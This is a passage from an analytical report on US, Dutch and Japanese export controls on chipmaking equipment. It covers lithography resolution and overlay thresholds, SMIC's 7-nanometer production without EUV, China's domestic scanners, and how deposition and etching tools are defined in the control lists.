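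Both Korean companies are still upgrading their Chinese NAND fabs. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that they are increasing equipment spending there through 2027, and Samsung told Reuters that it was working closely with Washington. They may be using equipment that Commerce approved earlier or has agreed to treat as maintenance. They may also be using ordinary tools made outside the United States, since the extended Footnote 5 rule does not cover NAND.

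SK Hynix's plans for Dalian led to an open disagreement over what counts as expansion. The company wants to install US tools in a cleanroom that it built in 2023 and has left empty. It argues that this would not add capacity because the room already exists, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). That is hard to accept, since SK Hynix wants the tools to make more chips. Its financial argument is stronger. Revenue from Dalian would have helped its US subsidiary, Solidigm, build two NAND fabs in New York for about $45 billion. By early November, Commerce had neither approved nor formally refused the license, and the companies were negotiating a separate one for maintenance in 2027.

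In early December Solidigm gave up its option to lease the New York site, according to a Reuters report cited by Ma (2026) in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. A few days earlier, Lee (2026) had warned in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that the United States was burdening the companies whose investment it wanted. Commerce still has a reasonable basis for caution, because a chipmaking machine can run for decades and the fab around it may change owners in that time. The Dalian fab belonged to Intel until SK Hynix began taking it over in 2021.

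## Lithography machines: wavelength, resolution and overlay

A seller can apply an export-control entry for a tool without knowing what the customer does in its fab, because the entry describes the machine itself. This approach works best for lithography, because a fab cannot print a finer pattern than its lithography machines allow, and the Dutch company ASML makes nearly all the machines that advanced fabs use. But the entries have to define those machines by numbers, and until 2023 they covered none of the immersion machines ASML had ever sold because one number was badly chosen.

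### How a scanner prints a pattern

The lithography machines in advanced fabs scan a narrow band of light across the mask, and a lens projects the pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions during the scan, until the machine has printed a rectangle of up to 26 by 33 millimeters. The machine repeats this about a hundred times to cover the wafer. A modern machine can finish more than 250 wafers an hour.

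The smallest feature it can print depends on three things:

feature size = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. In air it cannot exceed 1, and the best dry machines reach about 0.93. Immersion DUV machines fill the gap between the lens and the wafer with water, which bends light more strongly than air and raises the aperture to 1.35. The process factor, k₁, covers everything else, including mask design, the angle of the light and photoresist quality. Fabs have lowered k₁ over the years, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

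This limit exists because a pattern of fine parallel lines splits light into separate beams, which spread farther apart as the lines get finer. The lens has to catch at least two of the beams to reproduce the lines. At a factor of 0.25, the two beams enter at opposite edges of the lens. If the lines were any finer, one beam would miss the lens and the resist would receive uniform light. The formula gives the half-pitch, so a machine with a limit of 38 nanometers can print lines spaced 76 nanometers from center to center.

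A larger aperture also reduces the depth of focus, the range within which the image is sharp. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Change of the light source for exposing equipment to argon-fluoride excimer lasers* gives a second formula, in which this depth is inversely proportional to the square of the aperture. Doubling the aperture would halve the feature size but cut the depth of focus to a quarter, so the wafer would have to be much flatter.

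### The constant that decided what the entry covered

Before the 2023 change, entry 3B001 covered a lithography machine if its light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometers or if it could print features of 45 nanometers or less. Under a technical note, exporters had to calculate the feature size with the formula above and a fixed factor of 0.35. The European Union (2022) used the same limit and factor in its own list. *Annex a ECCN categories*, a copy of the US list from the technology distributor Westcon-Comstor, has the older wording.

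For the best immersion machines, the formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 50.0 nanometers. This is above the 45-nanometer limit, so the entry did not cover them. ASML advertised these machines with a resolution of 38 nanometers, which would have brought them under the entry, but the entry used the formula instead of the advertised figure.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the 45-nanometer limit but changed the factor to 0.25. The same machine now has a calculated resolution of 35.7 nanometers, so it meets the resolution test.

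| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | Aperture | Feature size with 0.35 (nm) | Feature size with 0.25 (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best dry DUV | 193 | 0.93 | 72.6 | 51.9 |
| Best immersion DUV | 193 | 1.35 | 50.0 | 35.7 |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 14.3 | 10.2 |

The Bureau's explanation of the revised entry discusses overlay but doesn't mention the factor. Someone who compared only the headline limits would have seen 45 nanometers in both versions and concluded that the resolution test hadn't changed.

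With the old factor, a 193-nanometer machine would need a numerical aperture of 1.50 to reach 45 nanometers. Water limits the aperture to about 1.44, so no immersion machine could meet the threshold. With the new factor, the machine needs an aperture of 1.07, which is possible only with immersion. The resolution test therefore now separates immersion machines from dry ones, and improvements to either type will not change that.

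A factor of 0.35 was presumably a fair estimate of what fabs could achieve when governments agreed on it. ASML's figure of 38 nanometers implies a factor of about 0.27, well below that estimate. The factor cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and this physical limit is a safer constant for a regulator's formula than an estimate of current practice.

### The EUV entry

EUV machines are covered without this calculation because their light has a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometers, and the entry covers anything shorter than 193. The newest version has a larger aperture of 0.55 but uses the same light, so it is covered too. No manufacturer sells a scanner with a wavelength between 13.5 and 193 nanometers, so there are no borderline cases. Separate paragraphs of the entry cover machines that don't project light through or off a mask, such as those that press a mold into the resist or write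 with an electron beam.

The license requirement for EUV machines applies to many countries besides those under a US arms embargo, while the requirement for immersion machines applies only to the embargoed countries and Macau.

Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask must also be a mirror, made of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. The 2023 rule added entries for equipment that deposits these layers, tools that handle EUV photoresist, and pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the mask. A country that obtained an EUV machine would still need these supporting products to run it well.

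Under pressure from the United States, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's executives that the US government believed one might be operating in China. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, 2026). An EUV machine weighs well over 100 tons and needs regular attention from ASML's engineers, so the claim is hard to accept without published evidence.

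### Multiple patterning and overlay

The resolution formula limits a single exposure, so a fab that needs finer lines can print them in two interleaved sets. For wires 20 nanometers wide and 20 nanometers apart, a spacing similar to that of TSMC's first 7-nanometer process, each set repeats every 80 nanometers, which an immersion machine can print.

The gaps are equal only if the second exposure lands exactly between the lines of the first. An overlay error of 2.4 nanometers narrows one 20-nanometer gap to 17.6 and widens the next to 22.4. If the fab aligns both exposures to an older layer underneath, each has its own error, and the combined error is typically √(2.4² + 2.4²), or 3.4 nanometers, which is 17 percent of the gap. On a machine with a 1.5-nanometer overlay, the combined error is 2.1 nanometers, or 11 percent. Wires that are too close can short-circuit or interfere with each other,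 so the difference affects how many chips work.

A second method depends less on overlay. The fab prints temporary lines 80 nanometers apart, coats their sides with a thin film, and dissolves the lines. This leaves two walls of film for every original line. The walls are 40 nanometers apart, and their spacing depends mainly on the thickness of the film. The fab can repeat the process to reduce the spacing to 20 nanometers. But it still has to cut the walls into separate pieces to make a useful circuit, and each cut must be within a few nanometers of its intended position. If the cuts are close together, they need several exposures of their own.

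Overlay also separates new immersion machines from old ones, which resolution cannot do. ASML reached an aperture of 1.35 in 2007 and has stayed there, so the legal formula gives the same resolution, 35.7 nanometers, for a machine from that year and one from last year. The Bureau said it added overlay because these machines reduce edge placement error, the distance between where a feature's edge should be and where it ends up.

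The regulation uses "dedicated chuck overlay". A chuck is the platform that holds the wafer, and ASML's machines have two, so that one wafer can be measured while the other is under the lens. The definition compares patterns printed by the same machine, and "dedicated" means that the wafer also returns to the same chuck. These conditions are close to the best case. A busy fab often prints successive layers on different machines, which aligns them less closely, so the error on its real products is larger than the legal figure. But an exporter can find the legal figure in the manufacturer's specification.

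### Two overlay bands and three Dutch decisions

The 2023 entry covers immersion machines with an overlay of 2.4 nanometers or less, and it divides them at 1.50.

| Overlay (nm) | ASML models | Dutch license required since | Main US measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 or less | NXT:2000i and later | September 2023 | List entry |
| Above 1.50, up to 2.4 | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | September 2024 | List entry, plus a zero percent rule for advanced fabs |

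ASML specifies an overlay of about 1.4 nanometers for the NXT:2000i and 1.6 for the NXT:1980i, so the dividing line falls in a gap of 0.2 nanometers, roughly the width of one silicon atom. The line is convenient for sorting ASML's 2023 catalog, but a fab's capabilities do not change abruptly at that point.

The division had political origins. The Netherlands already required licenses for the better machines from September 1, 2023, and ASML warned Chinese customers not to expect these machines from the start of 2024. The Dutch government also partly revoked a license for 2023 shipments of two newer models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

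The United States also wanted to restrict the next models down, but the usual 25 percent allowance for US content prevented this. BIS therefore removed the allowance for machines in the upper overlay band if they were going to be used to make advanced chips, so that any controlled US content brought them under the restriction. This makes the entry depend on the definition of an advanced-node chip. ASML said the rule restricted sales to "a limited number" of advanced facilities. The company could still sell an NXT:1980i to a Chinese fab that made ordinary chips.

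BIS added an exception for machines from a country that controls them itself. Members of the Dutch parliament had asked what the American rule meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML was struggling to keep up with two licensing systems, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its own license requirement to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains that the company then had to apply to the Dutch government, instead of the American one, for licenses to export these models. The US rule had pushed the Netherlands to restrict these exports itself, because that was the only way to take back control of them.

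In January 2025 the Dutch government announced that it would extend its export controls to certain measuring and inspection equipment from April 1. It has resisted much tighter controls on lithography. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November 2026 that a US bill to ban sales of all immersion machines to China went "far, far too far", as Quell reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

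### SMIC's chips without EUV

SMIC's chips suggest that keeping EUV machines out of China does not keep advanced logic out. In 2022 TechInsights took apart a Bitcoin-mining chip and concluded that SMIC had made it with a 7-nanometer-class process. In September 2023 it found an improved version of the process, called N+2, in the main processor of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it must have used immersion DUV. These machines print 28-nanometer-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nanometers with multiple patterning, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). SMIC's progress was predictable, because TSMC had begun mass-producing 7-nanometer chips the same way in 2018.

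SMIC was already selling these chips before the Dutch license requirement and the new factor of 0.25 existed. It had bought its immersion machines while the old formula gave them a resolution of 50 nanometers. Its success is therefore evidence against the old entry and against relying on EUV controls alone, but it is weak evidence about whether the overlay bands work.

SMIC's progress since then has been slow. In 2025 TechInsights found that the processor in a new Huawei laptop, which many had expected to be a 5-nanometer chip, still used N+2. That December it identified a newer process, N+3, in a Huawei phone. It judged N+3 to be an extension of SMIC's 7-nanometer technology, considerably less dense than the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung. After more than three years, SMIC had not fully made the move from 7 to 5 nanometers, which took TSMC about two years with the help of EUV.

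The evidence on yield is weaker, because neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes figures. The Financial Times reported in early 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for its 5- and 7-nanometer processes and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later the newspaper reported that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips had risen from about 20 percent to nearly 40 percent.

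The 40 percent yield on Huawei's AI dies partly reflects their size, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. A phone processor has roughly a sixth of the area. If defects fall at random, a process that yields 40 percent on the large dies would yield 0.4^(1/6), or about 86 percent, on the small ones. This is a rough estimate, because some faults are not random and designers can switch off faulty parts of an AI chip and still sell it. But it helps explain how SMIC could supply processors for millions of phones while it struggled to make AI accelerators.

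Volume is even harder to estimate. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Counts of Huawei's AI chips don't reliably indicate SMIC's output, because Huawei had obtained a large stock of dies from TSMC through an intermediary. Hua Hong has also worked on 7-nanometer chips, so SMIC may no longer be the only Chinese company making them.

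Multiple patterning explains part of the cost. A layer that takes four immersion exposures occupies a machine for four times as long as a layer that takes one, and each exposure needs its own etching, cleaning and measuring. With EUV, a fab can often print the same layer in one exposure. Withholding EUV made 7-nanometer chips more expensive for SMIC to produce and 5-nanometer chips very difficult, but it did not keep the company from going below 14 nanometers, where the definition of an advanced logic chip begins.

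### Machines already in China

Control-list entries for new machines don't affect the machines a fab already owns. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024, partly because customers bought what they still could. About 350 of ASML's immersion machines, worth more than $25 billion, now operate in China, according to *Lithography War*, an essay by @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field.

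If a tenth of these machines, 35 in all, worked only on 7-nanometer chips, each made 3,000 exposures a day, and every wafer needed 50 immersion exposures, they could process about 63,000 wafers a month (35 × 3,000 × 30 ÷ 50). That is many times the several thousand that Hua Hong was planning. The real limit is lower, because some of the machines are too old or inaccurate and most belong to fabs that need them for other products. Still, the number of machines in the country doesn't seem to be limiting China's production of advanced logic chips.

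The owner of an immersion machine can improve its overlay by replacing the wafer stage, the sensors or the software that corrects for heat in the lens. If such a change improves the overlay from 2.5 to 2.3 nanometers, the machine becomes equivalent to one that BIS restricts. A limit on overlay is therefore easy to get around unless it also applies to upgrades. By January 2025 BIS had added entries on items designed to improve the resolution or overlay of immersion DUV machines, so a supplier can no longer sell a machine just short of the restricted level and later supply a kit that brings it up to that level.

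These entries work only if the company supplying the kit obeys them. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines with secondhand stages, lenses and sensors. It is also hard to distinguish an upgrade from a repair. A replacement sensor may restore the machine's original overlay, or it may be a later version that improves on it.

Unlike wavelength, overlay gets worse without regular servicing. Stages wear, lenses drift and lasers need new parts, so an unmaintained machine gradually becomes less accurate until it is good enough only for older chips. If ASML stopped servicing the machines in advanced fabs, they would probably lose accuracy well before they stopped working.

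*Lithography War* argues that ending service would be a serious mistake, because Chinese toolmakers could then maintain the machines themselves, take them apart and collect the operating data that ASML uses to develop new models, which even the fabs cannot see. The concern about data deserves attention, since measurements from hundreds of working machines would be very useful to a competitor. The concern about taking machines apart is less convincing, because a fab can already sacrifice one old machine out of 350 if the government asks it to. A Chinese toolmaker would need years to learn from the machines, while the loss of service would affect the fabs much sooner. Whether ending service is worthwhile depends on how close China is to building its own machines.

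### China's own lithography machines

In late July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. ASML's shares fell more than 7 percent on the Monday the news came out. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna in a story that The Standard ran as *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*.

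The phrase "mass production" overstated the company's plans. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT (James, 2026, *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*). Reuters's source said the machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) describes the first units as machines for validation on production lines, and compares five a year with ASML's 130.

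| Machine | Developer | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | Shanghai Aishengna | First units for trials in fabs, with about 20 more planned for 2027 |
| Front-end machines of unstated type | SMEE | Entering volume production, according to the company |
| EUV | State-backed project | Prototype that has made no chips |

Accounts differ on whether the first five immersion machines have arrived. Reuters reported that delivery was planned during the year, while DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that Aishengna had already delivered them for trials at 28 nanometers. In both accounts, the machines are at the trial stage. A fab has to run a new lithography machine for months to find out how often it breaks down and whether its overlay stays steady from wafer to wafer.

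The program grew out of several older ones. One belonged to Yuliangsheng, a startup whose immersion machine SMIC had been testing since September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, quoted in Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*. Most of the components in the new machines are Chinese.

According to All About Industries' *China plans delivery of five own DUV lithography machines this year*, Chinese media compare the machine with ASML's NXT:1950i, introduced in 2008. ASML specified that model's overlay at about 2.5 nanometers, just outside the wider US band. If the comparison is fair, the Chinese machine would be useful for 28-nanometer chips and for the less demanding layers of advanced chips, which would free SMIC's better ASML machines for the finest patterns. It would be a poor choice for the most demanding layers of 7-nanometer chips. It may also perform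 worse than the comparison suggests, since a machine can meet a specification in a test and fail to hold it over thousands of wafers.

Even if Aishengna meets its targets, it will have delivered about 25 machines by the end of 2027, equal to 7 percent of the number of ASML machines already in China. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not make immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Five machines on trial don't settle whether that forecast is right, although headlines a month later treated it as already wrong. If 20 machines a year are entering ordinary production and running reliably by 2028, the forecast will look much too cautious.

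*Lithography War* is even more skeptical and points to Nikon, a Japanese company whose immersion machines it rates as highly as ASML's. Advanced fabs don't buy Nikon's because they have built their processes around ASML's machines. But Nikon sells to customers who could choose ASML. A Chinese fab that cannot get a better machine has much more reason to put up with a domestic one and help its maker fix the faults. The essay accepts a version of this point, since it argues that continued sales of some ASML machines keep Chinese competitors out of the market.

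SMEE, China's longest-established lithography company, said in November 2026 that its machines for making chips on wafers were moving into volume production and that more than 90 percent of their key components came from China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The announcement doesn't establish that these are immersion machines. SMEE has long sold dry machines, which BIS's entry doesn't cover and which China could use in large numbers to make ordinary chips.

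A Chinese EUV machine is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype earlier that year. It could generate EUV light but had still not made a working chip by August 2026. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML showed a prototype in 2001, and EUV did not enter mass production of chips until 2019. China may go faster because it can learn from ASML's work, but besides a light source, the machine needs mirrors polished to within a fraction of a nanometer and has to keep running day and night.

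## Deposition and etching tools: entries written around process steps

Etching and deposition machines have no single number comparable to a lithography machine's resolution. The same chamber can cut a wide trench for a car chip or a narrow fin for a phone processor, depending on the gases, temperature and power the fab chooses. Most of BIS's entries for these tools therefore describe a step in making a chip. An entry may name the material the tool adds or removes, the temperature, and the shape of the space it fills or cuts.

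### Filling a metal contact

A contact is a tiny metal plug that connects a transistor to the first layer of wiring. To make one, the fab etches a hole through an insulator and fills it, usually with tungsten. In chemical vapor deposition (CVD), gases flow over a heated wafer and react on its surface to leave a solid film. More gas reaches the top of a narrow hole than the bottom, so the film can close the opening before the hole is full and leave a gap inside.

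Atomic layer deposition (ALD) supplies the gases one at a time. The first gas sticks to the surface until no free sites remain, the tool clears away the excess, and a second gas reacts with the molecules left on the surface. Each cycle adds a fraction of a layer of atoms and then stops by itself, so the film is about as thick at the bottom of a hole as at the top. But ALD is slow. At 0.1 nanometers per cycle, a 10-nanometer film takes 100 cycles.

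Tungsten also normally needs a lining, called a barrier, between it and the insulator. A 3-nanometer lining leaves 81 percent of the cross-section of a 60-nanometer hole for the tungsten, but only 49 percent of a 20-nanometer hole. The lining conducts poorly, so small contacts slow the transistor down. Entry 3B001.d.12 covers tools designed to grow tungsten or molybdenum selectively without a barrier. The tungsten or molybdenum forms on the metal at the bottom of the hole but not on the insulating walls, so it fills the hole from the bottom up. A fab making 90-nanometer chips has room for a lining and little reason to pay for such a tool, so the entry matches advanced production well.

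Not every numerical limit in these entries narrows their scope much. Entry 3B001.d.7 covers ALD tools that fill a whole connection with tungsten, or deposit it in a channel less than 40 nanometers wide, at under 500 degrees Celsius. Fabs usually deposit tungsten below that temperature anyway, so the temperature limit excludes very little.

### Freeing the sheets of a gate-all-around transistor

Epitaxy is a kind of deposition in which new atoms line up with the crystal beneath them. Fabs use it to grow the alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium in gate-all-around transistors. Too much heat lets germanium drift into the silicon, which probably explains why entry 3B001.a.4 covers epitaxy tools that operate at 685 degrees or below. To be covered, a tool must also have a chamber that cleans the wafer before epitaxy.

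The fab then has to remove the silicon-germanium without damaging the silicon. This requires an etch that works sideways and removes silicon-germanium much faster than silicon. Directional etching can't do this because its ions cut straight down into the wafer. Two paragraphs of 3B001.c, one for dry etching and one for wet, cover tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon.

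If the silicon sheets are 40 nanometers wide and 5 thick, the etch has to travel 20 nanometers in from each side. At a ratio of 100, the outer edge of a sheet loses up to 0.2 nanometers from the top and 0.2 from the bottom, or 8 percent of its thickness. At a ratio of 20, it loses up to 40 percent. A toolmaker could avoid the entry's controls by selling a less selective machine, but its customers would get worse transistors.

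However, the entry covers a later generation of chips than the legal definition of an advanced logic chip does. FinFETs have no buried silicon-germanium layers to remove, so SMIC can make 7-nanometer chips without this tool. In a wet tool, the ratio also depends heavily on the liquid, which the fab may buy from a chemical company, so a machine sold for one liquid might meet the limit with another.

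### Deep holes in memory chips

The directional etching entry that matters most for memory is now 3B993.c.1. It covers tools that cut openings in insulating material that are less than 100 nanometers wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. To be covered, a tool must also have a pulsed power source and a valve that switches gases in less than 300 milliseconds. Pulsing gives waste gas time to leave the hole, and fast switching lets the fab alternate between gases that cut the floor and gases that protect the walls.

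The memory holes in YMTC's chips are roughly 100 nanometers wide. Their depth is about 27 times their width in the 32-layer chip and about 40 times in the 64-layer chip. The depth-to-width limit of 30 falls between these two generations, so the entry covers ordinary production as the 128-layer definition draws it. The entry also has a width limit, and a toolmaker could argue that a machine for holes just over 100 nanometers wide is outside it.

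The DRAM version fits the chip definition better. A DRAM capacitor stands in a deep, narrow hole, and entry 3B993.c.2 covers tools that etch such holes with a depth-to-width ratio above 30 and an opening under 40 nanometers. A square cell at the current area limit measures about 51 nanometers on each side, so a 40-nanometer hole leaves 11 nanometers between neighboring holes. CXMT's original cell would be about 67 nanometers on each side if square, so its hole could be considerably wider. This entry's criteria don't include valves or power sources, so a toolmaker can't avoid it by changing the hardware.

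Cryogenic etching is a test of how well these descriptions still fit the tools. The tool cools the wafer far below the freezing point of water, which helps reactive molecules stick at the bottom of the hole and reduces etching of the walls. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, said in 2023 that its version could etch a NAND hole 10 micrometers deep in 33 minutes. A year later, the US company Lam Research said its newest version reached the same depth with less than 0.1 percent variation in width.

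None of the etching entries uses wafer temperature as a criterion. A cryogenic tool for DRAM capacitors would fall under c.2 because of the holes it makes. A cryogenic tool for NAND would fall under c.1 only if it also had the pulsed power and the fast valve. If a toolmaker found that the cold process worked with a slower valve, the most capable NAND etching tool on the market could fall outside an entry that covers older ones. BIS could prevent this by removing the hardware conditions, as it did for DRAM.

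### Through-silicon vias

The holes for through-silicon vias are much larger, typically several micrometers wide, and go through silicon instead of insulator. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added two entries for the tools that make these holes, because HBM depends on the vias.

Entry 3B001.c.4 covers tools that etch the holes to a depth at least 10 times their width, at a rate of more than 7 micrometers per minute, with depth varying by no more than 2 percent across the wafer. BIS believes the depth-to-width ratio separates advanced packaging from older uses. It included the rate and variation limits because high-volume production needs speed and consistent results.

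At 7 micrometers per minute, a hole 50 micrometers deep takes about 7.1 minutes to etch. A tool that etches at 6 micrometers per minute is outside the entry and takes 8.3 minutes, so a fab would need roughly 17 percent more tools for the same output. That makes HBM more expensive but doesn't prevent a fab from making it. A toolmaker could also sell a faster machine with its speed limited and remove the limit later. In the December rule, BIS notes that unlocking a dormant feature can turn an uncontrolled item into a controlled one, but leaves its existing policies on such features unchanged.

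The other entry, 3B001.c.3, covers a later step. After the fab grinds the back of the wafer, an etching tool removes the last of the silicon above the buried ends of the vias. Grinding leaves the wafer slightly uneven, so the tool has to compensate for differences in thickness and detect when the vias appear. The entry requires both functions, along with at least two power sources and two gas sources. It would not cover a tool that achieved the same result with one power source.

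### From eleven items to long lists

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security started with eleven deposition items under 3B090 and no etching items. Most of these items involved cobalt or tungsten in contacts and wiring. The table shows how four descriptions changed over the next two years.

| Process | October 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten fill by CVD | Capable of bottom-up fill with gaps of 3 nm or less | Designed for selective bottom-up fill | Unchanged |
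| Tungsten contacts made in several steps | In a vacuum environment | High vacuum or inert gas between steps | No condition on vacuum |
| Carbon mask for etching | Not listed | More than 100 nm thick, stress below 450 megapascals | More than 2 micrometers thick, density above 1.7 grams per cubic centimeter |
| Directional etching with temperature zones | Not listed | Valve under 300 milliseconds, at least 20 zones | A second entry for valves under 500 milliseconds and at least 10 zones |

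The 2022 items were short, but some were too broad. One company told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that chipmakers had been using CVD tungsten tools to make chips of 90 nanometers and larger for more than two decades. BIS also received a complaint that the item on thin cobalt layers covered tools in wide use at 65 nanometers. It narrowed the tungsten item and dropped the cobalt one.

Another comment concerned a gap in the 2022 text, which covered tools that deposit cobalt by electroplating but not those that use electroless plating. Electroless plating deposits the metal by chemical reaction alone, without an electric current. BIS added it in 2023.

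BIS also replaced "capable of" with "designed for" in many entries, because the old wording could cover a tool for older chips if the tool could also perform an advanced step. The new wording is easier for toolmakers to apply, since they know what they designed a tool to do but may not know everything a customer could do with it. But it also gives them some control over how their tools are classified. A toolmaker could develop a tool for a permitted process and leave the customer to discover that it also works for a restricted one.

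In October 2023 BIS said that, with limited exceptions, fabs used the newly added tools only for logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or below or with non-planar transistors. In December 2024 it moved seven types of tools to the new entry 3B993, including deep-hole etching tools and some annealing and cleaning tools, because fabs also used them for ordinary chips. BIS judged that these tools did not justify a license requirement for all of China or a presumption of denial.

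The length of the lists has also produced mistakes. In one part of the 2023 rule, BIS says the old item on void-free tungsten filling became 3B001.d.11, and in another it says the item became d.7. BIS deleted d.11 in December 2024 because the paragraph's parameters did not cover the intended tools and three other paragraphs did.

A newer mistake could matter more. The December rule describes tools that deposit the insulator in DRAM capacitors from two metal-containing chemicals, but the legal text of both entries for these tools requires "more than two". Read literally, neither entry covers a tool built for exactly two.

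### Redesign and overreach

The amendments show that precise descriptions could exclude tools that produced the same result. Under the 2023 text, a tool for making tungsten contacts was outside the entry if the pressure between its chambers was slightly above the limit, even though it produced the same contact. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the limit because the pressure varies from system to system and the agency wanted to classify tools by their performance. It changed the epitaxy entry for a similar reason.

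The temperature zones, separately controlled areas of the plate that holds the wafer, are an even clearer example. They help the tool etch evenly from center to edge. A tool with 19 zones was outside the 2023 entry, and BIS responded by adding a looser entry that starts at 10. Having fewer zones may make a tool worse, but better software or gas flow could make up for some of the loss.

Naming a metal or a chemical also ties an entry to current practice. The 2023 ruthenium entry applied only if the tool used an organometallic compound, in which carbon binds to the metal. The molybdenum entry applied only to selective growth without a barrier. In December 2024 BIS added 3B001.d.18, which covers ALD of either metal with any type of metal compound, if the source can operate above 75 degrees and the chamber uses a gas containing hydrogen at a certain pressure. BIS would still have to add a new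 entry to cover a tool for a different metal.

These amendments don't prove that any company redesigned a tool to escape the controls. Redesigning a tool would often bring little benefit, because the end-use control also covers unlisted tools. It would help mainly with sales to fabs whose status is unclear and with tools made abroad.

Entries that describe what a tool does to the chip seem harder to avoid than entries that describe its parts, because a toolmaker can often change a valve, but a chipmaker can't do without a selective etch or a narrow, deep hole if its design requires one. But older chips may need the same shape, as 64-layer NAND does. BIS compromises by putting such tools in 3B993, where its restrictions depend mainly on the buyer.

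Entry 3B994 goes further by referring to advanced-node chips in its heading, which covers equipment "that enables" them. The entry then lists specific tools, including ion implanters with a beam current between 1 microampere and 5 milliamperes and an energy between 5 and 300 kiloelectronvolts. Those ranges are wide, and fabs need implanters for nearly every kind of chip.

If the heading is only a label, the entry covers many implanters that ordinary fabs buy. If it is a condition, the seller has to know whether the machine enables advanced production, which is the same difficulty sellers face under the end-use control. The heading is more likely a label, because BIS acknowledged that tools in this entry also have legitimate uses in ordinary production. In that case, the reference to advanced chips explains why BIS chose the tools but doesn't help a seller classify one. BIS says it will keep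 reviewing the entry for tools to add or remove.

### Japan's 23 items

Japan makes many of the same kinds of tools and controls them mainly by what they can do. The rules that took effect on July 23, 2023 apply to every destination and cover equipment that uses a specific technology or exceeds a specific performance threshold, according to *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, an introduction to translations by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) adds that Japan named no country but acted after talks with the United States and the Netherlands about restricting exports to China.

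Deposition accounts for almost half of the list. The International Energy Agency's policy record *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists 11 items for deposition, 4 for lithography, 3 each for etching and cleaning, and 1 each for annealing and inspection. Li, citing Japanese news reports, wrote that about ten suppliers were affected, including Tokyo Electron and the deposition specialist Kokusai Electric. Most of the items were for processes of 10 to 14 nanometers and below.

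The type of license an exporter needs depends on the destination. Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023), in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, explain that exporters can use general bulk licenses for trusted countries. For China, they need either an individual license for each sale or a bulk license limited to a customer with whom they have a continuing relationship. Exporters can still sell to China with a license, so the effect on China depends on how often Japan's trade ministry grants one.

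Several of Japan's numbers appeared in the US list half a year later. The table that Nakagawa and colleagues compiled from the March 2023 draft includes the 100-to-1 ratio for silicon-germanium, the holes with a 30-to-1 aspect ratio and openings below 100 nanometers, and the carbon mask more than 100 nanometers thick with a stress below 450 megapascals. The two governments evidently worked from similar technical descriptions.

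The US and Japanese entries later diverged. After BIS rewrote the carbon mask entry in December 2024, a tool for low-stress films 1 micrometer thick still met Japan's 2023 text but no longer met the narrower US entry. Japan's list is stricter on deep-hole etching tools. Under its 2023 text, a Japanese company needs a license to sell such a tool to any Chinese fab, including one that makes only 64-layer NAND, while BIS no longer requires a license for every Chinese buyer.

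The Japanese list is weaker for tools that fall just outside it, because it has no equivalent of the US test of the fab. An etching tool that misses the parameters doesn't need a license under the list, even if the buyer makes 7-nanometer chips. A Japanese seller can therefore usually classify a tool from its specifications, without finding out the node or layer count of the customer's chips. Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect* notes that Japan also has catch-all controls, which can apply to goods outside the 23 listed items.

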